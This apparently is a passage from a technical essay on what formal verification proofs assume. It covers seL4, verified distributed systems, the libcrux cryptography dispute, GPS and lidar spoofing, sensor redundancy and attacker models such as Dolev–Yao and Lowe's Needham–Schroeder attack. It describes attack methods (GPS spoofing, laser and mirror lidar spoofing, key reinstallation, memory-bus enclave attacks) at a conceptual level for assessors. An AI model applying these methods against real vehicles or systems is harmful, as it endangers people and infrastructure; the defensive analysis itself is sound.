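Developers who write programs for seL4 usually learn what the kernel does from its reference manual. The kernel's C code has been proved to follow its abstract specification, but Sison points out that nobody has proved that the specification matches the manual's English descriptions. A verified program that relies on those descriptions therefore relies on an unproved assumption. The match is especially hard to prove for calls that wait for another program, because the proof must account for everything the kernel might do before the call returns. Sison's group had almost completed proofs for a few such cases.

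Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the effects of unproved assumptions in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together and must cope with crashes and unreliable networks. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar stores data on several servers and is supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the message it answers.

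The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the systems with deliberately faulty networks and file systems, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs, nearly all of which the developers had confirmed or fixed. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

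Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When a duplicate of an old update arrived, a server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a request by including a line break, and the server then gave wrong answers to later requests. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs, in one case because the operating system had sent the tool a signal.

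Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including in the verified protocols, and found none in those protocols. When they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems, they found many protocol bugs. This is good evidence that verification worked for the parts it covered. The concentration of bugs at the boundary is weaker evidence about where bugs lie in general, because the researchers studied only three systems and excluded faults in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware.

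A specification can be incomplete even if everything around it works. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2024) presents FAST, a tool that looks for behaviour that a specification fails to constrain. FAST makes small changes to a verified program and checks whether each changed version still satisfies the specification. If one does, the specification has a gap. Some gaps are deliberate, because a specification need not settle every detail, so FAST uses the project's existing tests to infer which ones are. It helped confirm 13 blind spots in one open-source project and 21 in another.

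### The dispute over libcrux

HACMS assumed that its cryptography was correct. Cryspen, a company that develops verified software, tries to prove that parts of its cryptographic library, libcrux, are correct. In February 2026 a dispute began over what those proofs covered. In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software reported vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and objected to Cryspen's advertising, which promised "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software carries out cryptographic audits, so both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute.

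Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that the proofs covered only certain modules, which the code repository listed. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and said that nobody had found any in the verified code. He also pointed to HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, its developers had twice found errors in specifications, but users more often found bugs in its 1,800 accompanying lines of unverified C code.

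On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", described three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM, decompression, takes a d-bit number y and computes 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program can add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1664, the right constant for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 1 and y = 0, it therefore gave 832 instead of the 0 that the standard requires.

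Symbolic Software slightly overstated this error. It claimed that the specification disagreed with the standard on every input for five values of d, including 11, but for d = 11 and y = 0 both formulas give 0. Its main point stands, because a proof against this specification would have verified the wrong function.

Another error was a missing mathematical transformation in the specification of encryption. The last was a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit. A proof checker should reject such a lemma, but Symbolic Software found that Cryspen's default build settings accepted the proofs in that module without checking them, and found no automated test that turned full checking on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness.

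The program computed the right results in all three cases, so Symbolic Software had not found a fault in the running code, and in that narrow sense Bhargavan's claim about the verified code still held. But if nobody had run the proofs, users had less evidence that the code was correct than the documentation suggested. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reverifies all its code before accepting any change. That is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's account of the build settings.

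*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint from Symbolic Software, later reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reported that the two projects differed greatly in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

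### What an assessor can check

An assessor can ask for a list of everything outside the proof, including unverified code, libraries, tools and any proofs that the build accepts without checking. Rerunning all the proofs with full checking would have exposed the false lemma in libcrux. Rechecking does not reveal errors that the specification and the program share, so someone also has to compare the specification with the published standard. The assessor can test the boundary with unverified code by sending incomplete, duplicated and malformed messages across it. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

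The assessor also needs to know whether anyone verified this exact configuration, including the processor, code version and compiler settings. seL4's information-flow proof requires device interrupts to be disabled and the setup program to keep a spare copy of every permission that crosses a partition boundary. seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so without the spare copy, one partition could learn whether another still held a permission. This leak surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. An assessor can check for both conditions in the program that creates the partitions.

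Sometimes the verified design differs from the one people use. Murray and van Oorschot describe a security proof for WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. The proof covers a version with an extra message that was added to make the analysis easier, so it does not by itself establish that the original protocol is secure.

The assessor should ask who compared the hardware model with real chips, and whether those included the chip in this machine. Fox and Myreen tested their ARM model extensively against several processors. Such tests can reveal instructions whose results differ from the model's, but they are unlikely to reveal state that nobody thought to observe. Comparing the model with the manufacturer's manual can uncover documented features that the model omits, such as the exclusive monitor.

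Finding leaks through undocumented behaviour requires measurements on the machine itself. In experiments that Sison presented, one program read a secret number of cache lines from a buffer while another timed its own memory accesses. The times rose and fell with the secret number when the programs shared the buffer, but not when the kernel copied the data between separate buffers. An assessor can run the same experiment on the deployed processor, separately testing each component that programs share.

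## Checking the model of the environment: sensors and physics

Confirming that a drone's processor, kernel and cryptography all match their models does not show that the drone is where its software places it. The software gets information about the world only through sensors. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) lists GPS, motion sensors, wheel odometry, lidar, radar and cameras as the usual sensors on a driverless car. Each turns a physical signal, such as a radio wave or a reflected laser pulse, into numbers. A proof about the car is based on those numbers, so it must include an assumption about how closely they match the world.

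Encryption and isolation protect sensor readings only after the sensor has produced them. Suppose a drone's GPS receiver signs every position it reports, and a verified kernel carries the report to the flight controller. If an attacker transmits fake satellite signals, the receiver calculates a false position and signs it. The signature is valid because the report came from the receiver and nobody altered it on the way. The integrity property also holds because the policy permits the receiver's driver to write the position. A geo-fence like the one on the HACMS helicopter would compare the wrong position with its boundary, and the aircraft could leave its permitted area without any software fault.

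### False radio, sound and light

According to Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, GPS satellites transmit from more than 20,000 km away with about the power of a couple of light bulbs, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower their signals. Jamming drowns the signals in noise and leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver reports a false position or time. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver that locks on to a stronger counterfeit has no direct way to reject it. Jamming can also aid spoofing. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, says in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming in conflict zones first makes receivers lose the true satellites,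 and when they search for new signals, they find the louder false ones.

Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Many contain tiny moving parts that sound can shake, making the sensor report movement that is not happening. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, includes several that used sound or electromagnetic interference in this way. Drones depend heavily on these sensors to stay level. PX4, a widely used autopilot program, runs its fastest control loops 400 times a second, which leaves little time to check each reading.

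A false reading does not always cause an accident. Most vehicles combine readings from several sensors into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues stress that a false signal matters only if its effect survives fusion and every later stage. The sound attack, for example, works only if the motion sensors dominate the combined estimate.

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who shines other pulses at it can make it detect false objects or miss real ones. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false car less than 5 m from a modern lidar. They argue that a moving false car at medium range could be enough to make the victim's software predict a collision and brake hard. They traced this attack on a diagram that experts drew by hand from published work, so the attack is a good candidate for testing,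 but the diagram is weaker evidence than a road experiment.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reports physical attacks on the lidar of moving cars. In the earlier physical tests it lists, no target drove faster than 5 km/h and no attack worked from more than 15 m. The researchers built a roadside device that tracked a car's lidar with an infrared camera and kept a laser pointed at it, even when the car was 110 m away and travelling at 60 km/h. One attack that hides objects succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, which the paper gives as its braking distance at that speed. In tests on a car controlled by Autoware, a popular driving program, the car failed to detect an object the size of an SUV. The tests included a hard crash into a mock parked car.

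The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and an attacker who knew the lidar's height, so the success rates may not hold on bends or hills. The results still matter for a car's safety guarantee, because it has to cover straight, flat roads.

Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting to try to recognise their own pulses. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but researchers believe it encodes a secret in the interval between two pulses. Sato and colleagues designed a second attack for these lidars, and it succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away. A more elaborate code would either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distance, which would shorten the lidar's range. Engineers therefore cannot strengthen this authentication as freely as they can lengthen a cryptographic key.

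Even perfect authentication would not stop every attack on lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary flat mirrors can add objects to a lidar's view or hide real ones, without any electronics. A lidar places each object in the direction it sent the pulse. If a mirror redirects the pulse, the lidar measures the length of the path correctly but puts the object in the wrong place. The pulse is the lidar's own, so checking who sent it would not detect the attack. The researchers demonstrated the effect on Autoware and used a driving simulator to test different arrangements of mirrors safely.

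### Navigation interference in 2025 and 2026

Lidar attacks are still mostly confined to research, but false and missing navigation signals are now routine in some regions. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reported that within 24 hours of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, some ships' instruments showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. The shipping-intelligence firm Windward found that interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region on 28 February 2026. By the third quarter of the year, Windward was counting an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. Faragher attributes to interference two groundings and a collision in 2025 that together cost close to $100 million.

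Aircraft recordings show a similar problem. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports 30.9 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2022, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures do not measure spoofing, for which IATA was still developing an indicator. IATA considers spoofing the greater safety risk because crews take longer to notice it, and a false position sometimes triggers no cockpit warning. Signal loss also affects flights outside war zones. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase since September 2025 in the airspace of Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

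Most of these ships and airliners were affected unintentionally. Armed forces interfere with navigation mainly to stop drones and missiles, and civilian craft nearby receive the same signals. A delivery drone can therefore lose its position even when nobody is trying to attack it. Crews can look out of the window or use radar, but a drone has only the alternatives its designers gave it. If the drone's guarantee assumes accurate GPS, an assessor should ask how often GPS has failed where it will fly.

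### What published guarantees assume about sensors

The survey by Li and colleagues that produced the transfer rule also shows how rarely researchers state such assumptions. From the 104 papers, they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more subject labels, 637 in total. Modelling, which includes how researchers simplify a system and how well the result fits, accounted for 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Sensing includes noise and delay, while perception means interpreting the data, such as recognising a shape as a pedestrian.

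Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but Li and colleagues found that papers promising it seldom state how reliably the system must detect obstacles. A car cannot avoid an obstacle it fails to notice, yet assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of those behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or feasibility.

The survey excluded security research, so it cannot show how often security papers state what an attacker might do to a sensor. Li and colleagues also warn that their sample probably contains too many papers on modelling and verification, and that some assumptions about sensing may have been counted under the broad label for simplified systems. Authors may omit assumptions for lack of space, so the 8.5% describes only what researchers write down. Engineers who build real vehicles may check much more, but someone reading a paper that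 omits its sensing assumptions still cannot tell what the sensors must do for the guarantee to hold.

Yang and Ozay, whose paper is in the survey, make a precise assumption. They prove a safety property on the condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer can check this condition against a vehicle's records, and the proof no longer applies if a jammer blocks more than k of m consecutive measurements. The condition does not cover measurements that arrive but are false, which need a separate limit.

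Li and colleagues recommend stating limits on noise, missing data and delay, as well as minimum detection rates for objects that matter to safety. They also ask researchers to show how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen. A minimum detection rate is not enough for security, because an attacker can deliberately cause detection failures.

### A braking guarantee and a false distance

A simplified example shows how a correct proof can precede a crash. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is:

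distance while reacting = 20 × 0.5 = 10 m

distance while braking = 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 m

total = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

The car's designers assume that its distance sensor is never wrong by more than 1 m:

|measured distance − true distance| ≤ 1 m

They therefore program the car to react when the measured distance falls to 44.3 m. They correctly prove that, if the assumption holds, the obstacle is then at least 43.3 m away, so the car stops in time.

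Now an attacker makes the sensor report distances that are 10 m too long. When the sensor reports 44.3 m, the obstacle is really 34.3 m away. The car travels 10 m while it reacts, which leaves 24.3 m for braking. Its speed v at the obstacle follows from the standard formula for constant braking:

v² = 20² − 2 × 6 × 24.3 ≈ 108

v ≈ 10.4 m/s

The car hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h. Its software calculated correctly, its brakes worked and nobody changed a message, but the sensor's error exceeded the assumed limit of 1 m (A in the transfer rule).

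An attack that hides the obstacle completely, as in Sato's experiments, breaks the proof's separate assumption that the sensor will detect the obstacle. The limit on error only covers how accurate a reading must be once the obstacle is detected. Li and colleagues found that many safety claims leave out conditions like detection.

The braking rate is also an assumption, about physics. On a wet road the same car might manage only 3 m/s². Even with a perfectly accurate sensor, the car would react 44.3 m from the obstacle, have 34.3 m left for braking and hit it at about 13.9 m/s, which is faster than in the sensor attack even though no attacker is involved.

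Physical limits can also combine in ways that nobody considered. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car whose planner could order a sharp turn while another component limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed, to protect the steering. The car could then miss the turn and head for a concrete barrier. Its safety system would brake, which would tighten the steering limit and could leave the car stopping and starting in the middle of a junction. A proof that the planner's path avoids the barrier would have assumed that the car can follow that path.

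### How much error to allow

The designers could have made the braking guarantee cover the attack by assuming a larger sensor error. If the error can be up to 10 m, the car must react when the measured distance is 53.3 m. It then stops in time even if the reading is 10 m too long. But it stops 10 m before the obstacle if the reading is accurate, and 20 m before it if the reading is 10 m too short. This is acceptable on an empty road, but awkward in a queue of traffic and possibly dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

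In other situations, a wider error limit leaves the car with no action it can prove safe. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If its measured position may be off by more than 0.8 m, no measurement can prove that it is inside the lane. A controller that may take only provably safe actions then cannot continue driving, but it cannot prove that stopping is safe either, because the car might stop across two lanes.

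Natural errors can exceed that margin. According to Phonandroid's *Une tempête solaire pourrait provoquer des accidents de voitures autonomes*, researchers found that a solar storm on 11 November 2025 made GPS positions nearly 10 m less accurate. They warned that errors of only 1 to 2 m could cause catastrophic problems for autonomous vehicles. If the assumed limit on GPS error were wide enough to cover that storm, a vehicle could not rely on GPS alone to stay in its lane.

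Drone designers face the same choice when they decide which GPS errors should raise an alarm. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* points out that most defences for single drones ignore shifts of up to about 10 m because ordinary GPS error can look the same. A stricter alarm would go off during normal flights. A single drone is often safe when it is 10 m off course, but drones in a swarm steer by their neighbours' positions, so a small shift in one can make others collide. If every drone's position might be 10 m wrong, the measured positions of two drones would have to be more than 20 m apart to prove that the drones are not in the same place, which rules out close formation.

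Slowing down is often the easiest way to tolerate larger errors. At 10 m/s, the car in the example needs only 13.3 m to stop. If it still reacts when the measured distance is 44.3 m, it can tolerate a reading that is 31 m too long. Designers can therefore state one guarantee for normal speed with a narrow error limit and another for low speed with a wide one, although the car then needs a runtime monitor to trigger the slowdown.

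### Redundant sensors

Adding a second sensor also reduces dependence on the first. Suppose the car in the example also measures distance with a camera and reacts to whichever reading is shorter. An attacker who lengthens only the lidar's readings no longer causes a crash, because the camera's reading reaches 44.3 m in time. However, a false obstacle in either sensor's readings now stops the car, so the added protection against collisions also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car.

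A rule that ignores the odd reading out would reduce that problem, but it needs at least three sensors. If there are only two and they disagree, the software can tell that at least one is wrong but not which. With three, it can follow the two that agree, as long as the attacker cannot falsify two at once.

Engineers often calculate the benefit of a second sensor by assuming that the two fail independently, which overstates the benefit when the same condition can disable both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 appears in fog too thick for either sensor to detect it, both miss at least one in 10,000, which is at least 100 times the calculated rate. An attacker can do even more damage by looking for conditions in which both fail.

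Zhang and colleagues list several attacks in which one cause affects two sensors. In one group, a single physical object escaped detection by both camera and lidar. Another attack falsified GPS signals to distort the lidar's picture. The car moves during each lidar scan, so software corrects the scan using the car's estimated motion, and a false position can spoil the correction. Sound can distort camera images and disturb motion sensors, even though the two devices are very different.

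Many systems depend on GPS in ways that are easy to overlook. On an airliner, GPS feeds the clocks, the weather radar and the system that warns of high ground. IATA lists false and missing "pull up" warnings among the possible effects of interference. Ships broadcast their positions to one another through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions, but those positions come from GPS. *From Hormuz to the cockpit* (Kassas, 2026) describes how spoofing therefore creates "ghost ships" on other vessels' screens. This also means that AIS does not give a captain a fully independent check on a GPS position.

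Satellite systems such as GPS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou provide only limited independent checks on one another. IATA says that receivers using several of these systems can improve reliability, but it questions how well they work against interference across the whole range of satellite-navigation frequencies. Motion sensors provide a more independent check, but only if the attacker cannot measure the same motion. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* (2025) considers an attacker who measures it with a device attached to the vehicle.

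Driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi have had to deal with real GPS interference. Autogo, which began commercial service there in March 2026, says its cars compare GPS with cameras and lidar and discard false signals (*How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels*, The National, 2026). This is sensible because radio interference with GPS does not directly affect cameras or lidar. But the claim comes from the operator, without published error rates, and covers only GPS interference. It gives little reason to expect the cars to cope if someone also pointed a laser at the lidar.

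An assessor can check whether each pair of sensors shares a power supply, clock, position data or correction software, and whether any physical condition affects both. If two sensors can fail from the same cause, the guarantee should count them as one for that cause. A backup sensor must also keep working for as long as the main one is unavailable. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that aircraft receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. A drone that can navigate without GPS for only five minutes may need to land before its receiver works again.

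## Checking the model of the attacker

The amount of sensor error a guarantee must tolerate depends on who might cause the error and what equipment they have. An attacker model lists what the attacker can see, do and compute, and a proof based on it doesn't cover attacks that require anything else. UW PLSE recommends asking whether attackers run a program on the same machine, have physical access to it or work from a distance. For a drone, someone at a distance can record and send radio messages. Malware in the camera software can also time its own memory accesses, and a thief can open the case.

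### The Dolev–Yao attacker

A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages by which machines identify one another or agree on keys. The standard attacker in formal proofs about protocols comes from *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). This attacker can obtain every message on the network. It is also a legitimate user, so it and other users can start conversations with each other. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a secret key that decrypts it. The attacker cannot break encryption, so an encrypted message reveals nothing to it without the secret key.

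Backes and Schunter (2006) write these powers as rules in *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*. Let B be the set of messages the attacker has seen, let {M}K be message M encrypted with key K, and let K⁻¹ be the key that decrypts it. Then B ⊢ M means the attacker can work out M from B.

M ∈ B ⇒ B ⊢ M

B ⊢ M ∧ B ⊢ K ⇒ B ⊢ {M}K

B ⊢ {M}K ∧ B ⊢ K⁻¹ ⇒ B ⊢ M

The attacker can use whatever it has seen, encrypt with any key it knows, and decrypt if it has the matching key. It can send anything it can work out, and each reply it sees is added to B. A proof of secrecy shows that no sequence of these steps produces the secret. No rule lets the attacker guess a key. Larger models add rules for signatures, random numbers and other operations.

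Even this attacker can defeat a badly designed protocol. In an example from Dolev and Yao, A encrypts a secret for B and writes its own name, unencrypted, beside it. B confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for whoever's name is on the message and sending it back. The attacker intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with its own and forwards it, and B returns the secret encrypted for the attacker. Dolev and Yao proved that a version with the sender's name inside the encrypted part is secure. Adding another layer of encryption around the secret in that version makes the protocol breakable again.

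### A dishonest participant

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) already assumed an intruder who could alter, replay and forge messages on every communication path. But its protocols were designed for participants "that choose to communicate securely". *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) points out that this intruder controls the network but is not one of its users.

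Their public-key protocol lets two machines confirm each other's identity. Suppose A is an operator's ground station with public key Ka, B is a drone with public key Kb, and each already has the other's public key. Na and Nb are random numbers that A and B generate for this conversation only.

1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

Only B can decrypt the opening message, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is there. Only A can decrypt B's reply, so when Nb comes back, B concludes that A is there.

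Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, analysed this protocol with a logic that tracks what each participant is entitled to believe. They derived that A and B each end up believing that the other accepts a secret number as known only to the two of them. The analysis also exposed the weakness that each side had to assume the public key it received was current. They state in the introduction that they made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" (participant).

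Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, let the intruder be a legitimate user. In the drone example, this could be a maintenance contractor's computer, I, which has its own key. The attack begins when the ground station contacts the contractor for an ordinary reason:

1. A → I: {Na, A}Ki
2. I → B, posing as A: {Na, A}Kb
3. B → A, but I intercepts it: {Na, Nb}Ka
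4. I → A, forwarding the same message: {Na, Nb}Ka
5. A → I: {Nb}Ki
6. I → B, posing as A: {Nb}Kb

The contractor cannot decrypt the drone's reply, so it forwards the reply to the ground station. The reply has the form the station expects from the contractor, so the station decrypts it and sends Nb back. The contractor then sends Nb to the drone, which accepts the contractor as the ground station. The contractor now has both random numbers, which the designers had suggested using to authenticate later messages. In Lowe's example, a bank takes the place of the drone, and the intruder asks it to transfer £1,000 from the account of the user being impersonated.

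Adding the responder's name to the second message repairs the protocol. The message becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka, so the ground station sees the drone's name instead of the contractor's and stops the exchange.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a model checker to examine the original protocol and a repaired version. In the original, the initiator A accepted a conversation with the responder B only if B had taken part, but B could accept one with A when A had not tried to contact B. The model checker found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system, where one initiator and one responder could each take part once. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on the repaired protocol in a system of any size would imply an attack in the small one.

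The attack came seventeen years after the protocol was published. Lowe wrote that an incorrect proof of the protocol had appeared, apparently meaning the one by Burrows and colleagues. Paulson reports Needham's view that the protocol did what it set out to do, since the attack is impossible if every user is honest. That assumption was easy to misread, however, because A and B are both honest in Lowe's attack and only a third user cheats. The proof also used an idealised version of the messages, in which B's reply includes the statement that Nb is a secret shared by A and B. The real reply contains two numbers and no mention of B. Lowe's repair adds B's name to it.

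Assuming that every participant in a drone fleet is honest means assuming that nobody ever steals or infects a machine that holds a key. Few operators could defend that assumption, so most need a proof against Lowe's attacker. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure with a real cryptographic implementation instead of idealised, unbreakable encryption.

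### An honest device that repeats itself

A model can give the attacker full control of the network and still miss an attack if it omits something that honest devices do. This happened with Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point agree on a fresh key through a four-way handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan et al., 2005) proved that the handshake authenticates both sides and keeps the key secret.

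The handshake works as follows:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device replies with its own random number, and both sides compute the same key from the two numbers and a secret they already share.
3. The access point confirms the key.
4. The device acknowledges this and installs the key, which means that it starts to encrypt data with it.

The device combines the key with a counter that increases with every packet. A counter value must never repeat with the same key, because an eavesdropper could then compare the two packets and recover their contents.

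Radio messages often get lost, so the access point repeats its confirmation if no acknowledgement arrives. Many devices reinstalled the same key when they received the repeat, which set the counter back to its starting value. Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that an attacker could trigger this deliberately by holding back the acknowledgement. The attacker could then decrypt packets and, with some encryption options, forge them. Every Wi-Fi device Vanhoef and Piessens tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

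The 2005 theorem remained true. He and colleagues had proved that an attacker cannot learn the key or pass as the access point, and the attack does neither. Their model did not represent how a key is installed or the counter that goes with it. Users wanted their traffic to stay private (G in the transfer rule), but the proof established only that the key did (Ĝ). A stronger attacker in the model would not have exposed the gap, since a Dolev–Yao attacker can already delay messages.

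Manufacturers changed their software so that a repeated confirmation no longer resets the counter. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then modelled the handshake together with the counters, repeated messages and data encryption, and proved that the corrected protocol resists key reinstallation.

Backes and Schunter describe a similar failure in a protocol for a program that travels from shop to shop collecting price offers. Each shop signs its offer and links it to the previous one, and according to a machine-checked proof, no shop could alter earlier offers unnoticed. But a dishonest shop could send out its own program, collect new, genuinely signed offers from the earlier shops, and substitute them for the originals. The proof did not cover an attacker who starts a second round of shopping, though Backes and Schunter do not blame the person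 who wrote it. They propose a shared catalogue of attacker capabilities that researchers extend whenever they discover a new one, so that later proofs can at least cover everything in the catalogue.

### When the attacker holds the machine

Needham and Schroeder also assumed that each participant had a secure environment for computing. Trusted hardware enclaves are meant to provide one even on a computer controlled by someone else. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates so that even the operating system cannot read it. Newer products protect a whole virtual machine in the same way. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running, which is called attestation. A remote user can then check the software before sending it secrets.

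In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a device placed between the processor and its memory chips. *Battering RAM* used about $50 of equipment to access data in Intel's SGX enclaves and defeat the attestation of AMD's protected virtual machines. *WireTap* used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the secret key with which an Intel processor signs its attestations. *TEE.fail* extended such attacks to newer computers with DDR5 memory and to Intel's protected virtual machines, at a similar cost. All three exploited a design tradeoff in which the processors, to encrypt large memories quickly, do not check that the contents are the most recent ones and always encrypt the same data in the same place the same way.

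Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside the scope of their products' protection. In *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, Gruss describes a similar reply to attacks on protected virtual machines through side channels, without physical access. One of these attacks let an attacker find a six-digit login code in at most 60 guesses instead of up to a million. Manufacturers answered that this was "not part of our threat model", or that programmers should write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. Gruss objects that general-purpose software cannot be written that way, although these products were meant to protect any virtual machine without changes.

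Excluding physical attacks is easiest to defend for a computer in a locked data centre, where the operator can control who approaches it. Even there, the exclusion makes enclaves less useful, because many customers buy them to avoid having to trust the operator, whose staff can enter the room. The exclusion is hard to defend for delivery drones, which land in gardens and crash in fields. A thief can take one home and work on it for weeks, and a guarantee that assumes no physical access stops applying once someone picks up the drone.

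The researchers attacked servers that had removable memory modules. A small drone may have its memory soldered to the circuit board, or have no enclave, so an assessor cannot assume that the same equipment would work on it. But the results show that physical access can be cheap to exploit, and calling physical attacks "out of scope" gives the drone's owner no evidence that attacking the drone would be expensive.

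Designers of unattended machines can instead assume that someone will capture one and limit what the captor gains. If every drone has its own keys, a stolen drone reveals only its own messages, and the operator can stop accepting its keys. The rest of the fleet must then remain secure even though one member is dishonest, as one participant was in Lowe's attack. Attestation makes the captor's gains harder to limit, because a stolen attestation key could let an ordinary computer pose as a genuine drone running approved software. A server that relied on attestation alone would send that computer whatever it sends to real drones.

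### Choosing the attacker's strength

The moral hazard that Murray and van Oorschot warned about is hard for outsiders to detect. A designer who cannot prove that a stolen drone keeps its keys secret can assume that attackers never touch the drone, and can still use the word "secure" in the theorem.

If a model assumes an attacker who can do anything, no security guarantee can be proved. No system can promise that radio commands will arrive if the attacker can always jam the radio, which is why the HACMS team excluded jamming from its availability requirement. Similarly, an attacker who knows every key can read every message. Backes and Schunter hoped that models based on real cryptography would eventually allow proofs against all attacks, known and unknown. Such models let the attacker run any efficient computation, but Damgård points out in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*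 that they still specify what the attacker can observe. A protocol that is secure against someone who sees only its messages may be insecure against someone who can also measure radiation from the equipment. Protection against every possible attack is also often too expensive, as Anderson notes in his textbook chapter *Protocols*.

Where a stronger attacker costs little to include, there is a good logical reason to include it. Lowe states a lemma about attackers who follow the Dolev–Yao rules:

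B ⊢ M ∧ B ⊆ B′ ⇒ B′ ⊢ M

An attacker who has seen more can work out everything that an attacker who has seen less can. A proof that M stays secret from an attacker with the larger set B′ therefore also covers any attacker with only part of B′. Giving the HACMS red team root access inside the camera's virtual machine had a similar advantage, because isolation that withstands an attacker with full control of the camera software also withstands one with partial control.

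A model that overstates one of the attacker's abilities can still miss attacks that use an ability it leaves out. The Dolev–Yao model, for example, gives the attacker control of the whole network, which almost no real attacker has, but no way to measure how long a reply takes. Gruss argues that a model more pessimistic than reality is safe only when there is no adversary, because an adversary can attack in a way the model doesn't cover.

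Damgård gives an example that shows why security is harder to prove against a stronger attacker. An attacker records all the encrypted messages to a fleet of drones, then captures one drone, reads its key and its messages, and uses them to choose the next one to capture. It seems obvious that the attacker learns only the messages sent to the captured drones. The usual way to prove this is to show that someone who knew only those messages could fake everything the attacker sees. With ordinary public-key encryption this proof fails, because the faker must produce the encrypted messages before learning what they should contain, and cannot change their contents afterwards.

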